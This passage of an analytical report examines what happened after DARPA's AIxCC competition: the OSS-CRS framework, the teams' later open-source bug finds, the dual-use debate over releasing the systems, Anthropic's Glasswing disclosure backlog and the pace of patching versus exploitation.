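All seven teams released their code, as the rules required. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Every system was built for the competition's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each system was also built as a single unit, so nobody could easily combine one system's fuzzer with another's patcher.

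"Largely unusable" is a little harsh on some teams. According to the paper, Trail of Bits, Theori and FuzzingBrain had released versions that run on one machine, and Shellphish had published instructions for running its system that way. Chin and colleagues, several of whom helped build Atlantis, were also presenting their own solution. But their criticism applied equally to Atlantis, which was one of the three systems with no local version.

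OSS-CRS is a framework that runs parts of different systems on an ordinary computer and caps what each can spend on models. Moving Atlantis's three bug-finding systems into it took only about one to four person-days each, though the work was easier for people who already knew the code. The moved versions omit some parts, such as concolic execution, which had contributed little in the final.

They then ran the resulting system on eight OSS-Fuzz projects for up to 24 hours each, using 16 processor cores and at most $50 of model credits per run. It found ten new bugs, three of them of high severity. When they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six. Some of the projects had been fuzzed for years, so finding anything new in a day is a good result. It also suggests that Atlantis keeps much of its value on a far smaller budget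 than it had in the final.

OSS-CRS still needs a project to be in OSS-Fuzz format with at least one harness. More than 1,000 open-source projects already meet this requirement, but anyone using it on another project has to set these up first.

### What the teams have found since

OpenSSF has since taken over OSS-CRS as one of its projects. Three of the teams have kept looking for bugs in open-source software, and their totals are larger than the total from the final. The figures below for Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug come from Woeste, and those for FuzzingBrain come from the team's own page, as of February 2026.

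| Team | Bugs found | Projects | Confirmed or fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | not given | not given | not given |

Team Atlanta's 25 bugs probably include the ten from the OSS-CRS paper. They are in software such as PHP, the database cache memcached, and U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices. The U-Boot result suggests that the method can work on some firmware, presumably where the code can also run on an ordinary computer. Twelve of 42-b3yond-6ug's bugs are in the Linux kernel and related components.

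These finds are better evidence of practical value than the zero-days from the final, because so many maintainers have confirmed or fixed them. They are weaker evidence of autonomy, because the teams chose their own targets, had no six-day deadline, and could correct their systems as they went. Chin and colleagues also reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to a project. Diecks writes in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OpenSSF will help people check reports and patches before they reach maintainers, because too many patches that pass automatic tests are still wrong.

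FuzzingBrain's method also removes one of the competition's limits. Its models write new harnesses, and fuzzers then run them, typically for 20 hours or more. The team rates 22 of the 62 bugs it found as high or critical severity. One was a heap buffer overflow in simdutf, a text-conversion library used by Node.js. The maintainers responded promptly and released a fix.

Other maintainers took longer. FuzzingBrain says that CUPS, the printing system, and Apache Avro fixed bugs within days, while BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, had fixed none of its five bugs.

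A few of FuzzingBrain's targets are much closer to critical infrastructure than anything scored in the final. V2X Hub connects vehicles with roadside equipment such as traffic signals, and Libmodbus and OPC UA software let industrial machines communicate. The team lists five bugs across these three, including two high-severity stack overflows in V2X Hub, and marks only one as fixed. It names V2X Hub and Libmodbus among the projects with longer patch cycles and less fuzz testing. The sample is very small, but in these projects finding the bugs seems to have been easier than getting them fixed.

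Woeste describes only the teams themselves using their systems, on open-source projects, and names no hospital, utility or equipment supplier that has adopted one. Team Atlanta's first commercial plans were in another field. In the podcast episode *AIxCC Part 2*, the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, talks about auditing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. He also plans to integrate Atlantis with OSS-Fuzz. That could help hospitals and utilities more than selling to them directly, because the projects they depend on could benefit without running a CRS themselves.

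## Whether such systems help defenders or attackers more

A program that finds bugs can serve both defence and attack. The maintainer of a library and a criminal who wants to break into a server running it both start by looking for a flaw and an input that proves it is real, such as a PoV from Atlantis. The maintainer then has to write a correct patch and release it, and users have to install it. The attacker has to turn the crash into something useful, such as control of the program, and find a machine that still runs the vulnerable version.

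AIxCC tested whether systems could find vulnerabilities, which is the first step for both attackers and defenders, and write patches for them. The final did not test the later steps of an attack, such as taking control of a program or breaking into a network, so the scores do not show how well any of these systems would carry one out. It also did not test defending a live network, which would mean spotting intruders or installing patches on machines already in use.

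### The decision to release the systems

The teams released their systems under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, four of them on the day DARPA named the winner. These licences can't forbid particular uses, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Attackers can therefore get the systems as easily as defenders.

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued in the agency's announcement that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge". Part of his reasoning was that attackers already use AI. Carney said at DEF CON, the hacker conference where DARPA presented the results, that "there is no excuse not to leverage this flavor of automation", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

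In an appendix on ethics, Zhang and colleagues concede that insights into how a cyber reasoning system (CRS) works "could inform the development of malicious automated tools". They reply that a CRS both finds and repairs bugs, and so follows the philosophy of OSS-Fuzz, which holds that defenders benefit if they can find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

The comparison with OSS-Fuzz is limited because Google runs OSS-Fuzz as a service that reports bugs privately to maintainers, whereas a downloaded CRS reports them to whoever runs it. An attacker can also run the system with patching turned off. The argument that these systems favor defenders holds only if defenders run them and act on the results.

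DARPA seems to have understood that defenders benefit from these systems only if they use them. Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, reports that the organisers had been meeting regularly with more than 40 government agencies about using the tools. The teams would receive the extra $1.4 million in prizes only in stages, as they showed that infrastructure organisations were using their systems. Free software helps with the cost, but it still needs people to run it, and Sabin points out that water systems, rural hospitals and local governments often lack the time and staff to improve their defences.

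Releasing the systems probably gave attackers little in 2025 that they couldn't get elsewhere. Good fuzzers were already public, the systems were hard to run outside the competition, and nearly all of them relied on commercial models, whose providers can close suspicious accounts. But these obstacles are shrinking. Frameworks such as OSS-CRS make the systems easier for everyone to run, including attackers, and people can run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider monitors their use.

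### What each side has in its favour

Unlike attackers, defenders can check code before it is released. AIxCC's delta scans imitated this. If a system catches a bug at that point, no user has to install a fix. Most of the bugs that the finalists found and plain fuzzing missed came from delta scans, so a CRS may be most useful at this stage. A company that sells closed software has a further advantage because it has the source code and most attackers don't.

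Attackers have an easier task in other respects. They need only one unpatched bug, while a defender has to deal with all of them. They also don't have to write a correct patch, which was the hardest part of the job for the finalists. The systems in the final found 11 planted bugs that none of them fixed. In real software, an attacker who found those bugs first could have used them before defenders had a fix.

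The ability to analyse a code change helps attackers too. When an open-source project fixes a flaw, the fix is public, and anyone who can work out what it repaired knows the flaw in every copy that lacks it. Better tools for reading code make this faster, so users have less time to install the update before attackers can use the flaw.

Whether these systems help defenders or attackers more depends mainly on whether defenders can write and install patches as fast as vulnerabilities are found. AIxCC couldn't settle this, because patches in the final only had to satisfy the organisers. The events of 2026 provide better evidence, although none of it concerns the measured performance or documented misuse of an AIxCC system.

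### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

The best public figures come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Unlike DARPA, Anthropic limited access to its model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies and open-source partners. Anthropic also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities itself, reports them to the maintainers, and publishes a running count on a dashboard and in a more detailed ledger.

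In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The number of fixes had risen by only 15 since September.

The dashboard gives a higher figure, with 629 of the flaws patched by November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two figures and found that the 629 includes every flaw that a project has released a fix for, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. In the table below, the May figures come from a copy of the dashboard text at Openwall, and the September figures come from Garrity's (2026) *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

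| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched (dashboard) | Marked fixed (ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | not given |
| Early September | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The dashboard is the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have fixed. It shows 208 new patches since September, while the ledger shows 15. VulnCheck has some interest in a dramatic story because it sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has some interest in making itself look good. But even Anthropic's figures show a growing backlog. Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, while the number without one rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

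The danger is somewhat smaller than that backlog suggests. More than half of the reports were less than about two months old, which left many maintainers little time to respond. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and warns that some of these may be false positives.

Checking the reports is itself a bottleneck. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the security firms it hired had reviewed only 6,376. In October, Anthropic began offering projects a scanner whose findings maintainers could sort themselves, which moved some of the work onto them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg of curl received 45 reports and had assessed 34. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were apparently still undecided.

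Cornelißen adds that since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the security team work, but anyone can now read about those flaws before curl fixes them.

A CRS could help here, since it delivers a PoV and a tested patch along with the bug. Maintainers do seem to act on well-checked reports. FuzzingBrain lists 36 of its 62 later finds as fixed. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search, says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He checked each finding a second time and reported it with evidence. Both figures are self-reported and come from hand-picked projects, but they are far above 12%. But Cornelißen acknowledges that careful checking limits how many flaws he can report.

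Having models write the patches as well doesn't yet remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complicated flaws in real software, varying the prompts and how freely the models could work. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

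The researchers chose hard cases and set a strict standard, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, reviewers had found the same kinds of mistakes in patches for the AIxCC bugs, so a year of improvements in the models had not eliminated them.

Large companies seem to be coping better than volunteers. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are a supplier's claims about its own partners, but it makes sense that companies with paid engineers can turn more reports into fixes.

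### From a released fix to an installed one

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic notes that its count of patched flaws doesn't guarantee that users have installed the patches. According to figures from the security company Rapid7, reported in Help Net Security (Pogorelec, 2026), 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure.

A recent example from health care is OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system that, by the project's own estimate, serves over 200 million patients. In November 2026, more than 100 of its flaws received CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy servers running vulnerable versions in seven countries. VulnCheck published a first batch of the flaws on November 8, and the first attacks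 arrived the next day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, in which intruders stole database passwords and installed backdoors.

The case shows that a clinic has little time to patch, whereas the healthcare sector takes 491 days on average. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses and targeted decoys, so the case doesn't show how many clinics were harmed.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has discussed with Risky Business (2026) why the advice to "patch faster" can help organisations only to a limited extent. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should decide what to fix first based on which flaws attackers are using and which of their own systems are exposed, rather than relying on severity scores.

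### What attackers have done so far

The number of published vulnerabilities has more than doubled in a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes "a majority" of the increase to bug-hunting with AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

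The number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, because the total doubled and the share exploited held steady. Defenders may therefore benefit less than it first appears from the tens of thousands of extra flaws that people are finding and reporting, even though attackers ignore most of them. The increase seems to conflict with what Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August, that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. Timing may explain the difference. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 new vulnerabilities in the first eight months of the year, so about 40,000 of the year's total appeared after August.

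The percentage of published flaws that are exploited is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock avoids calculating it because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in the software.

Few of the flaws that AI companies report seem to be exploited. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. In July, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). However, these figures cover only reported flaws. An attacker who finds a bug with AI keeps it secret, so it enters the statistics only if a defender notices the attack.

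Attackers may also gain more from using AI to speed up familiar methods than from using it to discover unknown bugs. The intruders on the OpenEMR decoys needed only publicly known flaws, whether or not they used AI. Installing existing fixes would do much more to stop such attacks than finding more zero-days.

AIxCC could separate finding bugs from breaking into networks because it set the competition's rules. Attackers do not have to follow those rules. They can use a general-purpose model for any step of an attack that the model can handle, and they do not need the software the AIxCC teams released.
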